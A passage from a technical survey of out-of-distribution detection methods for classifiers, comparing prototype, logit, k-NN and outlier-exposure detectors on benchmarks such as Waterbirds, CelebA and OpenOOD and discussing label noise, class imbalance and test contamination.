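In the example, the waterbird on land is misclassified and gets its own prototype. The bird on the muddy shore is still closer to the waterbird mean, so the second step groups it with the birds on water, and the third step moves it to the other group. The table gives the distance to the nearest prototype after each step, without the scaling to length one.

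| Image | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.03 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Waterbird on muddy shore | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Empty lake | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the third step, any threshold between 0.80 and 1 accepts all the birds and flags the lake. As with the lapdogs and wolfhounds, the class needed more than one prototype, but SPROD finds the groups from classification errors.

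### Results on five datasets

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other post-hoc detectors on five datasets, using a pretrained ResNet-50 that they did not train further. The unfamiliar images share spurious features with the known classes:

- Waterbirds: landscapes without birds.
- CelebA: bald men, for a task that separates blond from non-blond people. Most blond people in the training data are women.
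- UrbanCars: scenes with typical urban or country objects but no car, for a task that separates urban from country cars.
- Animals MetaCoCo: two animal classes left out of training, photographed against the same kinds of background as the 24 known ones.
- Spurious ImageNet: pictures of features that accompany a class, such as a bird feeder without the hummingbird.

The table gives the AUROC for four of the methods, and the FPR95 for SPROD.

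| Dataset | Softmax | Mahalanobis | k-NN | SPROD | SPROD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 90.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 4.7% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 61.6% | 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | 38.5% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 97.4% | 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7% | 62.9% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 83.1% | 58.4% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Average | 61.9% | 72.2% | 80.3% | 85.0% | 49.1% |

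SPROD's main advantage is consistency. On Waterbirds, Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet, at least one other detector came within 0.2 points of its AUROC, but it was a different detector each time. Mahalanobis distance, for example, did well on UrbanCars but badly on Spurious ImageNet. Three other detectors had a lower FPR95 than SPROD on Spurious ImageNet.

The average also combines very different results. SPROD missed about one in 20 landscapes on Waterbirds but almost all the bald men on CelebA, where its FPR95 of 93.7% was barely better than the 95% that random scores would give. Replacing the ResNet-50 with one of three other ResNets or a small version of DINOv2 left the CelebA AUROC between 61% and 64%.

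Zohrabi and colleagues note that CelebA has many labelling errors. They also found that SPROD and k-NN both did better on it with a small sample of the training images than with all of them. Another possible cause is that these networks hardly represent hair, so bald men have almost the same embeddings as other men. New prototypes can't separate embeddings that overlap in this way.

The softmax baseline's AUROC was below 50% on CelebA and UrbanCars, so it tended to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than known ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues converted SPROD's distances into softmax probabilities, its detection became much worse on the datasets with two classes.

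### Which steps of SPROD help

Zohrabi and colleagues tested each step on Waterbirds. When half the birds were on matching backgrounds, the plain class means from the first step did about as well as the full method. When 90% were, detection was worse at every step than in the half-matching case, but the drop was much smaller for the full method. The extra prototypes therefore help most when the spurious correlation is strong, which is the case the method was designed for.

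Grouping images by classification errors, as SPROD does, works only slightly better on average than ordinary clustering. Zohrabi and colleagues tested k-means, which groups nearby embeddings without regard to errors, with the same number of prototypes per class as SPROD. K-means had an average AUROC of 84.2%, compared with 85.0% for SPROD. The largest difference was on CelebA, where k-means scored 57.3% and SPROD 61.6%, while k-means was slightly better on Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet. Repeating SPROD's third step until the groups stopped changing gave an average of 84.6%, so a single pass was enough.

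The published algorithm sets no minimum group size. If just one picture of a leopard is misclassified as a bus, that picture becomes a prototype, and the detector accepts anything close to it. With 100 classes, a class can have up to 100 prototypes, some based on very few images. A k-NN score with a large k avoids this problem.

### Effects of fine-tuning

Engineers often fine-tune a pretrained network by training it further on their own classes. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for methods that use embeddings. This is probably because a network trained to separate two kinds of bird can discard features that distinguish a bird from an empty landscape, and learn to rely on the background instead.

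Fine-tuning could also disable SPROD's second step. After neural collapse, the nearest class mean gives the correct label for almost every training image, including waterbirds on land. SPROD then finds hardly any misclassified images to build extra prototypes from, so its prototypes are almost the same as the class means.

SPROD, which leaves the network unchanged, reached an AUROC of 98.3% on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-18. The method from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024), which learns a correction for class imbalance, had reached 83.3%, according to the comparison by Zohrabi and colleagues. The two results come from different papers, so the experiments may differ in other ways.

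An engineer who fine-tunes the classifier can keep the original network for detection, but this means running two networks, and the detector checks a different embedding from the one that produced the label.

Another approach is to compare components of an image instead of the whole image. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that whole-image embeddings often include backgrounds and other irrelevant features, which can make a detector miss more of the unfamiliar inputs. Its method is also designed to keep information about one region from affecting the representation of another.

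### Rare classes

Training sets often have many images of a few classes and very few of the rest. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures this with an imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. If the largest class has 500 images and the ratio is 100, the smallest has five.

An average of five embeddings is a poor estimate of the true class mean. On average, a new image from the class has a squared distance to the mean of n training images that is (1 + 1/n) times its squared distance to the true mean, or 20% more for five images. In high dimensions, most images of a class lie at nearly the same distance from the mean, so a small increase can push many of them past the threshold.

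Suppose each class is a round Gaussian cloud in 128 dimensions, and a threshold flags 5% of new images when the prototype is exact. The table gives the false-alarm rate when the engineer estimates the prototype from a limited number of images.

| Training images in the class | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 5 | 45% |

Real embeddings vary in fewer directions than those in the example, so the effect is probably smaller. But it shows how the same threshold can work for a common class and fail for a rare one.

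Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that existing detectors got much worse when the training data were unbalanced (*Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, 2022). They attribute this to networks struggling to tell images of rare classes from unfamiliar images, which leads to false alarms on the rare classes.

Common classes cause errors too. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* that networks often assign unfamiliar inputs to common classes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* attributes both problems to the different sizes of the regions that a network gives to common and rare classes.

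A better estimate of a rare class's mean doesn't change those regions, because they result from training, so the remedies also change the training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a contrastive loss that separates rare classes from unfamiliar inputs, and Miao and colleagues add an extra class for outliers. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains on additional outlier images, which must differ from the unfamiliar images in the test.

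### Mislabelled examples

If 10% of the images labelled "dog" show typical cats, the dog prototype moves 10% of the way toward the cat mean. This puts it part of the way into the gap between the two classes, where the embedding of a fox image might also fall. The calculation assumes that the embeddings stay the same, but training on wrong labels also affects them.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers, some of which they had trained with wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they used labels from online workers, with error rates of about 9%, 17% and 40%. Across all detectors and classifiers, the median AUROC fell by more than five points even at the 9% error rate.

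The table gives the AUROC for four detectors, each with the network that suited it best. SHE multiplies an embedding by the mean embedding of the predicted class, so it is the closest of the four to a plain prototype method.

| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | k-NN | SHE | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 93.6% | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| 9% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| 17% | 92.4% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
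| 40% | 86.7% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 82.5% |

Mahalanobis distance did better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%, so differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance. On Clothing1M, a set of product photographs from shopping websites, it scored higher with wrong labels (91.0%) than without them (87.1%).

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that SHE does worse than other distance methods because a class mean is too simple a summary when wrong labels make the class more varied. The evidence for this is mixed. SHE was already the weakest of the four with clean CIFAR-10 labels, and it lost less than the others at the 40% error rate. But on CIFAR-100, with a similar error rate, SHE lost 10.8 points, while Mahalanobis distance lost 5.1.

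They also tested whether wrong labels cause harm when the engineer computes the prototypes. For Mahalanobis distance, class means and covariance from the noisy training labels worked better than those from a smaller validation set with clean labels. For SHE, the difference was not significant. This suggests that an engineer shouldn't discard a large noisy dataset in favour of a very small clean one. It doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless, because on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the training set had 50,000 images and the validation set only 1,000.

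Wrong labels probably cause much of their harm during training. Large networks can memorise them, especially late in training, and stopping earlier improved almost all the detectors. Memorisation can also hide the problem from anyone inspecting the embeddings. A training image of a cat labelled "dog" may be embedded among the dog images, so the dog class looks compact even though new cat images are not embedded there.

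If the network hasn't memorised the wrong label, a cat mislabelled "dog" lies among the other cats, so SPROD counts it as a misclassified dog and creates a dog prototype there. SPROD can also label inputs by their nearest prototype, and it would then label real cats near that prototype "dog".

### Classes of unequal spread

A single threshold can also treat classes unequally, even when every prototype is exact. Suppose the embedding is a single number and two equally common classes follow normal distributions, a compact class with a standard deviation of 1 and a varied class with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold distance of 3.3 flags 5% of all known inputs, but 10% of the varied class and only 0.1% of the compact one. It also accepts an unfamiliar input that is 3 away from the compact class's prototype, farther than 99.7% of that class's inputs.

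Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance doesn't help here, because it scales both classes' distances in the same way. If one class has many more training images than the other, the shared covariance mostly describes that class. Using a separate covariance for each class would correct the difference, but engineers often have too few images per class to estimate them.

There is little direct evidence on how unevenly false alarms are spread across classes, partly because AUROC and FPR95 combine all classes. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate overall can flag nearly half the images of a rare class without noticeably changing either metric. Engineers can find such cases by reporting the false alarm rate for each class and, where they know the background or another relevant feature of the images, for each group within the class.

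They can also set a separate threshold for each class. In the example, thresholds of about 2.0 and 3.9 would each give 5% false alarms. This is again difficult for rare classes. With 20 held-out images of a class, a 5% false-alarm rate means one flagged image on average, and chance could easily make it zero or two.

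## How prototype methods compare with other detectors

An engineer who doubts the prototypes can choose a detector that doesn't use them. Some detectors use only the classifier's logits. Others compare an input with individual training examples, combine logits with embeddings, or rely on a network trained with sample outliers.

### Largest logit and energy

The softmax baseline ignores the overall level of the logits, because only their differences affect the probabilities. Two simple scores keep that information. One is the largest logit, and the other, the energy score, combines all the logits:

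S(x) = max_c z_c

S(x) = log Σ_c exp(z_c)

The cat-dog classifier gave the same 95% probability of dog for logits of 1 and 4 as for logits of −9 and −6. The largest logit is 4 for the first input and −6 for the second, and the energy scores are 4.05 and −5.95, so either score can be used to distinguish the two inputs. The largest logit and the energy score differ more when many classes have similar logits. If 100 classes all have a logit of 4, the largest logit is still 4 but the energy score is 8.6. The largest softmax probability is only 1%, so the softmax baseline would probably flag the input.

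Both scores also depend on the length of the embedding. Apart from a constant, each logit is the dot product of the embedding and a vector of weights, so doubling the embedding's length doubles the logits. Wang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, which probably explains why these two scores did best overall in their tests. In Müller and Hein's experiments, Mahalanobis distance missed some unfamiliar images because their embeddings were short. A short embedding usually lowers the largest logit, which makes the two logit-based scores more likely to raise an alarm.

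Logit scores need no training data and almost no extra computation. Like ReAct, ASH changes the embedding before the final layer computes the logits. ASH sets most of the embedding's values to zero and simplifies the rest.

### Combining logits with embeddings

ViM (virtual-logit matching), from 2022, adds an artificial logit for "unfamiliar" to the classifier's own.

1. Find the directions in which the training embeddings vary most.
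2. Measure the length r of the part of a new embedding that lies outside those directions.
3. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that the artificial logit is on average as large as the largest real logit on training images.
4. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the artificial one.

The probability of the artificial class is then

P_ood = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + Σ_c exp(z_c)]

Suppose images of a dog and an airplane both produce logits of 1 for cat and 4 for dog, and α is 2. If r is 0.5 for the dog and 3 for the airplane, P_ood is 5% for the dog and 88% for the airplane. ViM needs the training embeddings once, to find the main directions and α.

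Hybrids like ViM should help if logits and embeddings fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested this with a simpler hybrid that adds a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score. It improved detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat its components either. Combining the two signals can't help when an unfamiliar image has the same embedding as a familiar one.

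### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure, from 2018, changes the classifier instead of the score. The engineer collects images that belong to none of the known classes and trains the network to give them equal probabilities for every class. With K classes, the loss is

L = (average cross-entropy on known images) + α · (average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c)

If the cat-dog classifier gives a picture of an airplane a 95% probability of being a dog, the outlier term is 1.52. The term is lowest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%. After training, the ordinary softmax score serves as the detector.

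The table compares what the families require. The k-NN score appears in it as the main method that stores individual examples.

| Detector | Signal | Data needed | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, largest logit, energy | Logits | None | Almost none |
| Class prototypes | Embedding | Training embeddings, once | One distance per class |
| k-NN | Embedding | Training embeddings, stored | A search through them |
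| ViM | Both | Training embeddings, once | One projection |
| Outlier exposure | Logits | Outlier images and retraining | Almost none |

*OpenOOD v1.5* reports timings for batches of 200 ImageNet images. Softmax, largest logit and ReAct added very little time, while some other methods, including k-NN and CIDER, could take orders of magnitude longer. Stored training embeddings also carry a privacy risk, which matters more to a hospital than a few milliseconds of delay, because an attacker may be able to recover information about the training images from them.

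### Uncertain labels on familiar images

Logit scores rate an input as less familiar when the classifier's label is uncertain, even if the input is ordinary. For example, an ordinary ImageNet photograph of a desk can show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. It is reasonable for a classifier to divide its probability among the three, because any of them could be the official label.

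Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet pictures with several valid labels. They tested a large DINOv2 model and four networks trained on ImageNet. The networks were much less certain about these pictures than about other familiar ones, and logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Prototype scores may have similar trouble, since the embedding of a cluttered desk could lie between several prototypes, but the experiment tested only logit scores.

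Logit scores can also make the opposite error and miss unfamiliar inputs. For the "striped" class in Textures, the networks were as certain as they were about familiar images, and every logit score tested did about as well as chance. Li and colleagues found the same problem in a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's accuracy was 96%, but logit scores missed more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples isn't necessarily a mistake. QNLI is a better test because it pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

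Another approach compares the predictions of several networks, or of several versions of one network, and flags inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. In a small experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, they estimated the uncertainty in the final layer's weights. As they added training images of these three classes, the uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

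### The cost of outlier exposure

Training on outliers can make a classifier worse at recognising familiar objects that look different from those in its training images. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in the usual way and one with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their semantic-shift tests, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered classification accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images can also make them on a blurred or stylised cat.

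An engineer could easily overlook the loss of accuracy under covariate shift, because it appears only if the engineer tests for it. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that outlier exposure lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by only about half a point, from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, though Li and colleagues found a significant loss on ordinary images too.

The benefit of outlier exposure depends on choosing the right outliers. Wang and colleagues found that the method was nearly perfect on small benchmarks but performed poorly on large ones. They attribute the strong results mainly to overlap between the training and test outliers, and they found it hard to collect outliers that cover everything an ImageNet classifier might receive.

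An extra class for "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

### How OpenOOD tests detectors

Researchers used to choose their own test sets, so results from different papers were hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* provides common tests for about 40 methods, with four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR tests use these OOD images:

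- Near-OOD: the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet.
- Far-OOD: handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures and Places365.

For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes in the larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs. The developers found it hard to judge by subject which images resemble ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they sorted the sets into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors. Near-OOD results for ImageNet are therefore lower partly by definition.

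The developers also set aside images for choosing each method's settings. These include unfamiliar images from classes that don't appear in the tests, which avoids the worst form of tuning on test data. But the unfamiliar images come from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet, and both datasets also supply test images. The settings are therefore chosen with more information than an engineer would have without a sample of future inputs.

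The table gives the AUROC for methods from each family. SHE and the two Mahalanobis scores are the prototype methods that leave the network unchanged. The CIFAR figures are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18, while the ImageNet figures come from one ResNet-50.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
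| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Largest logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| k-NN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
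| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| SHE | 81.5% | 85.3% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 73.1% | 80.5% | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | – | – |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best post-hoc method on ImageNet and one of the worst on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, but the outliers it trains on resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD inputs, which look less like those outliers, several methods that use no outliers did better than outlier exposure.

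Relative Mahalanobis distance is the most dependable of the prototype methods on near-OOD inputs. Among the post-hoc methods, it ranks second of 20 on CIFAR-10, seventh of 20 on CIFAR-100 and fourth of 19 on ImageNet. Its seventh place on CIFAR-100 matters little because it is less than one point behind the top method. On far-OOD inputs, it ranks first on CIFAR-100 but only 14th on ImageNet. Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks 17th of 19 on both ImageNet tests.

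CIDER and ViM do much better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. The ImageNet comparison includes seven methods that change training without using outliers. Of these, CIDER has the highest AUROC on far-OOD images and the lowest on near-OOD images. ViM's artificial logit leaves out the directions with the most variance, the same directions that distinguished near-OOD images in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

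The ImageNet ranking also depends on the choice of classifier, which was a ResNet-50. When the developers tried two vision transformers instead, relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better, while ASH and ReAct worked much worse. The transformers classified about 81% of images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet, but were not clearly better for detection. These tests predate Mahalanobis++, so they don't include it.

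### Familiar classes in unfamiliar styles

*OpenOOD v1.5* includes a harder test called full-spectrum detection, in which the detector should accept familiar objects even when the pictures are corrupted, drawn in another style or newly collected. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points. The table gives the results for the softmax baseline and SHE.

| Method | Standard near | Full-spectrum near | Standard far | Full-spectrum far |
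|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

The detectors often flagged objects from known classes because the images looked unusual. These flags are false alarms unless the user also wants warnings about covariate shift.

Training on varied versions of the known images reduced the problem. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training picture, raised the full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of SHE, a simple prototype score, from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the benchmark.

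### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied more systematically how the choice of network affects the ranking. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. For both, they used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet as training data. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's embedding.

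They measured how many wrong predictions each detector would accept as its threshold changed, counting every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. Then they ranked the detectors and tested which ones were statistically indistinguishable from the best, which avoids calling one detector the best because of a tenth of a point. The table lists the methods that appeared most consistently in the leading groups.

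| Inputs to catch | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on known classes | Softmax, GEN | Softmax, GEN |
| Near-OOD | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid- and far-OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

CTM, a prototype method, compares an embedding with each class by cosine similarity. GEN computes a form of entropy from the softmax probabilities. NNGuide weights a logit score by the input's similarity to nearby training examples, and fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the final layer, and the kernel PCA score measures how poorly the main patterns in the training embeddings reproduce a new one.

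Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse. VGG-13's embeddings of Tiny ImageNet were close to collapse, which suits prototype methods, and CTM repeatedly ranked among the top detectors there. The transformer's classes were less compact, and its class means aligned less closely with its final-layer weights.

These results don't show that transformers are unsuitable for prototypes, because the two networks differ in pretraining as well as design, and either could be the cause. The comparison also leaves out relative Mahalanobis distance, the prototype method that did well on transformers in OpenOOD. Three of the four mid-OOD sets for CIFAR are scene collections, and one of these is a resized version of LSUN, which OpenOOD excludes because resizing leaves obvious traces in the images.

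The researchers also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and combines the results. It helped more as the number of classes grew, and did little for CIFAR-10. They used 50 runs per image, which is too much computation for many real-time systems.

### A prototype method for text

A language model represents a document as a sequence of embeddings, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A standard detector averages these embeddings and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the average of the training documents, which serves as a single prototype for the whole training set.

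Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that averaging a document's token embeddings can hide what makes it unusual. Suppose every familiar document has two tokens with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar one has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

Their method starts by rewriting squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions w_j:

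d² = Σ_j (w_j·z̄ − w_j·μ)²

Here z̄ is the document's average embedding and μ is the training average. AP-OOD replaces both averages with weighted ones. Each token z_s gets a softmax weight proportional to exp(β w_j·z_s), so tokens that point in direction w_j count more. The training set gets a separate prototype for each direction, and the method learns the directions from familiar documents. If β is 0, all tokens count equally, and the formula becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance when there are as many directions as dimensions.

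With the direction (1, 1) and a β of 1, the familiar tokens in the example have dot products of 2 and −2. The first gets 98% of the weight, so their weighted average is 1.93. The unfamiliar tokens both have dot products of 0, so their weighted average is 0. The squared distance between the two weighted averages is 3.7, whereas the ordinary averages were identical.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news articles. The OOD inputs were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from other newspapers (Newsroom), Reddit posts and chat conversations. The table gives the FPR95 for detectors that use the embeddings of the input text. Deep SVDD trains a network to place familiar inputs close to a single centre.

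| OOD text | Mahalanobis | k-NN | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 92.2% | 99.4% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Newsroom | 64.0% | 88.5% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 2.4% | 51.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Chat | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 60.6% | 27.8% | 4.7% |

Almost every method caught the chats, so most of the improvement comes from news articles that resemble the training data. Such articles matter in practice. According to Hofmann and colleagues, earlier researchers found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often outputs "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

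The gain was much smaller for English–French translation, where AP-OOD lowered the FPR95 from 77.1% to 70.4%, so it still missed about seven in ten unfamiliar texts.

### Baselines, tuning and retraining

When researchers copy a baseline from an earlier paper, their choice of paper can change how the methods rank. CIDER's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100, for example, is 46.9% in the paper that introduced it, 48.9% in the DHE paper and 40.9% in the PALM paper. A new method with an FPR95 of 44% would beat the first two figures but not the third. Rerunning every method on the same networks avoids this problem but takes more computation.

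Papers also differ in their test data. *OpenOOD v1.5* charted the test sets in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 values aren't comparable with those from most of the papers above.

Some early methods were tuned on the test data. *OpenOOD v1.5* lists ODIN and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector among them, and reports much weaker results for both when they are tuned on separate images. ODIN does worse than the softmax baseline on all four near-OOD tests. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector missed only 4% of house numbers in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but in *OpenOOD v1.5* its far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over house numbers and three other sets, is 74%. The networks also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

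Another problem is that when researchers compare a specially trained network with an ordinary one that uses a post-hoc score, the two may differ in both training and score. The next table separates these effects for near-OOD images on ImageNet, using AugMix as the change in training.

| Training | Softmax score | ASH score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 82.2% |

AugMix with ASH beats the ordinary softmax baseline by 6.1 points. ASH alone adds 2.2 points, AugMix alone adds 1.5, and the remaining 2.4 come from using them together. If a paper reported only the baseline and the combined result, readers could credit the whole gain to the new score, ASH.

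An engineer who can't retrain the classifier can use only the options in the first row. CIDER, PALM and outlier exposure all require retraining, so they are ruled out regardless of their benchmark results.

### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

A benchmark's "ID" and "OOD" labels can also be wrong. A photograph in a scene collection may show a dog, which is a known class for an ImageNet classifier. If the collection serves as OOD data, the benchmark penalises a detector for correctly accepting the dog. Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* summarises an earlier study by the creators of NINCO, which found that some widely used OOD sets consisted mostly of images containing objects from the known classes.

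If half the images in an OOD test set actually show known classes and look like ordinary training images, even a perfect detector can't distinguish that half from in-distribution images, so its AUROC is at most 75%. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of them, which gives an FPR95 of 47.5% even though it accepts no image that is truly OOD. A worse detector that responds to an irrelevant difference, such as image sharpness, could score better.

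Every image in NINCO was checked by hand for this reason. *OpenOOD v1.5* removes 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 for its CIFAR tests. It also avoids ImageNet-O, because the images in that dataset were chosen for fooling the softmax score of a ResNet-50, which makes the softmax score look worse than other detectors.

### A trained class in the OOD set

Balachandran found a different kind of contamination after getting a puzzling result from his document detector, which applies Mahalanobis distance to 77 measurements of the network's response. With memos as the unfamiliar class, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance, so it ranked memos as more familiar than documents from the known classes. Yet a linear classifier with access to the labels could use the same 77 measurements to separate memos perfectly from the known classes.

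The memos were familiar to the detector because the network had learned "memo" as one of its classes and the detector's reference data included the training memos. Balachandran had wanted a difficult near-OOD test, so he had chosen a class that resembled the others, but he had not removed it from the training data. The detector correctly accepted the memos, and the benchmark counted each acceptance as a miss. A familiar class should score about 50%, but the memos scored 33%, possibly because they had helped define what the detector treated as normal, while the comparison documents were new to it.

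He corrected the test in two ways. First, he kept the network and its reference data but replaced the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen. The AUROC rose to 93.6%. Second, he removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network with five random seeds. The table shows the average AUROC for memos before and after the second correction.

| Detector | Memos in training data | Memos removed |
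|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on the 77 measurements | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis on embeddings | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| k-NN on embeddings | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier with OOD labels | 100.0% | 98.5% |

The mistake changed the ranking as well as the scores. With the memos in the training data, k-NN looked best, but after the correction it came second to plain Mahalanobis distance on embeddings. The method with 77 measurements, which runs the network 26 times per document, was worse than both.

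Balachandran used the contradiction in his results to design a test for this kind of leak. The test flags a split if a linear classifier trained with labels separates the two groups almost perfectly, but no detector that uses only familiar data reaches an AUROC of 65%. He tried it on 20 experiments in which he had deliberately leaked trained classes into the detector's reference data, and on 32 clean ones. It flagged 18 of the 20 leaks and one of the 32 clean cases. The experiments use only four networks between them, so they are not fully independent.

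He then applied the test to 24 combinations of standard datasets and found only one suspicious case, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images. Those two datasets have different classes but similar pictures, so the result probably reflects the difficulty of telling them apart rather than a leak. The usual practice of taking OOD images from another dataset is therefore unlikely to introduce the error. The risk is greater for engineers who build their own near-OOD test by setting aside one of their classes.

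An AUROC below 50% doesn't prove there is a leak. The softmax baseline scored 46% on CelebA, where the likely problem was a spurious correlation. To find out which explanation applies, an engineer can remove the suspicious class from the detector's reference data and run the test again. Balachandran excluded the class this way in 20 of his clean comparisons, without retraining the network, and the test gave no warning in any of them.

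## Deciding whether to trust a prediction

Even after an engineer tests a detector on data free of such leaks, its score measures how familiar an input looks, while a person acting on the prediction needs to know whether the label is right. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can both be labelled correctly or incorrectly, so there are four possible cases, illustrated here with the cat-dog classifier.

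| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Ordinary dog labelled "dog" | Blurred cat labelled "dog" |
| Unfamiliar input | Cat in an infrared photograph labelled "cat" | Airplane labelled "dog" |

A perfect OOD detector flags the infrared cat and the airplane, but someone who wants to avoid acting on wrong labels needs the blurred cat and the airplane flagged. The classifier has no right label for an object from a new class, but it may still label a known object correctly when covariate shift changes how the object looks. The fourth premise, that flagged inputs are the ones whose predictions don't deserve trust, therefore holds for new classes but can fail under covariate shift. The blurred cat is a problem for the argument's conclusion because it passes the check with a wrong label.

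### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model's predictions during use, by the errors it catches. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs it labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) is the correct label of x}

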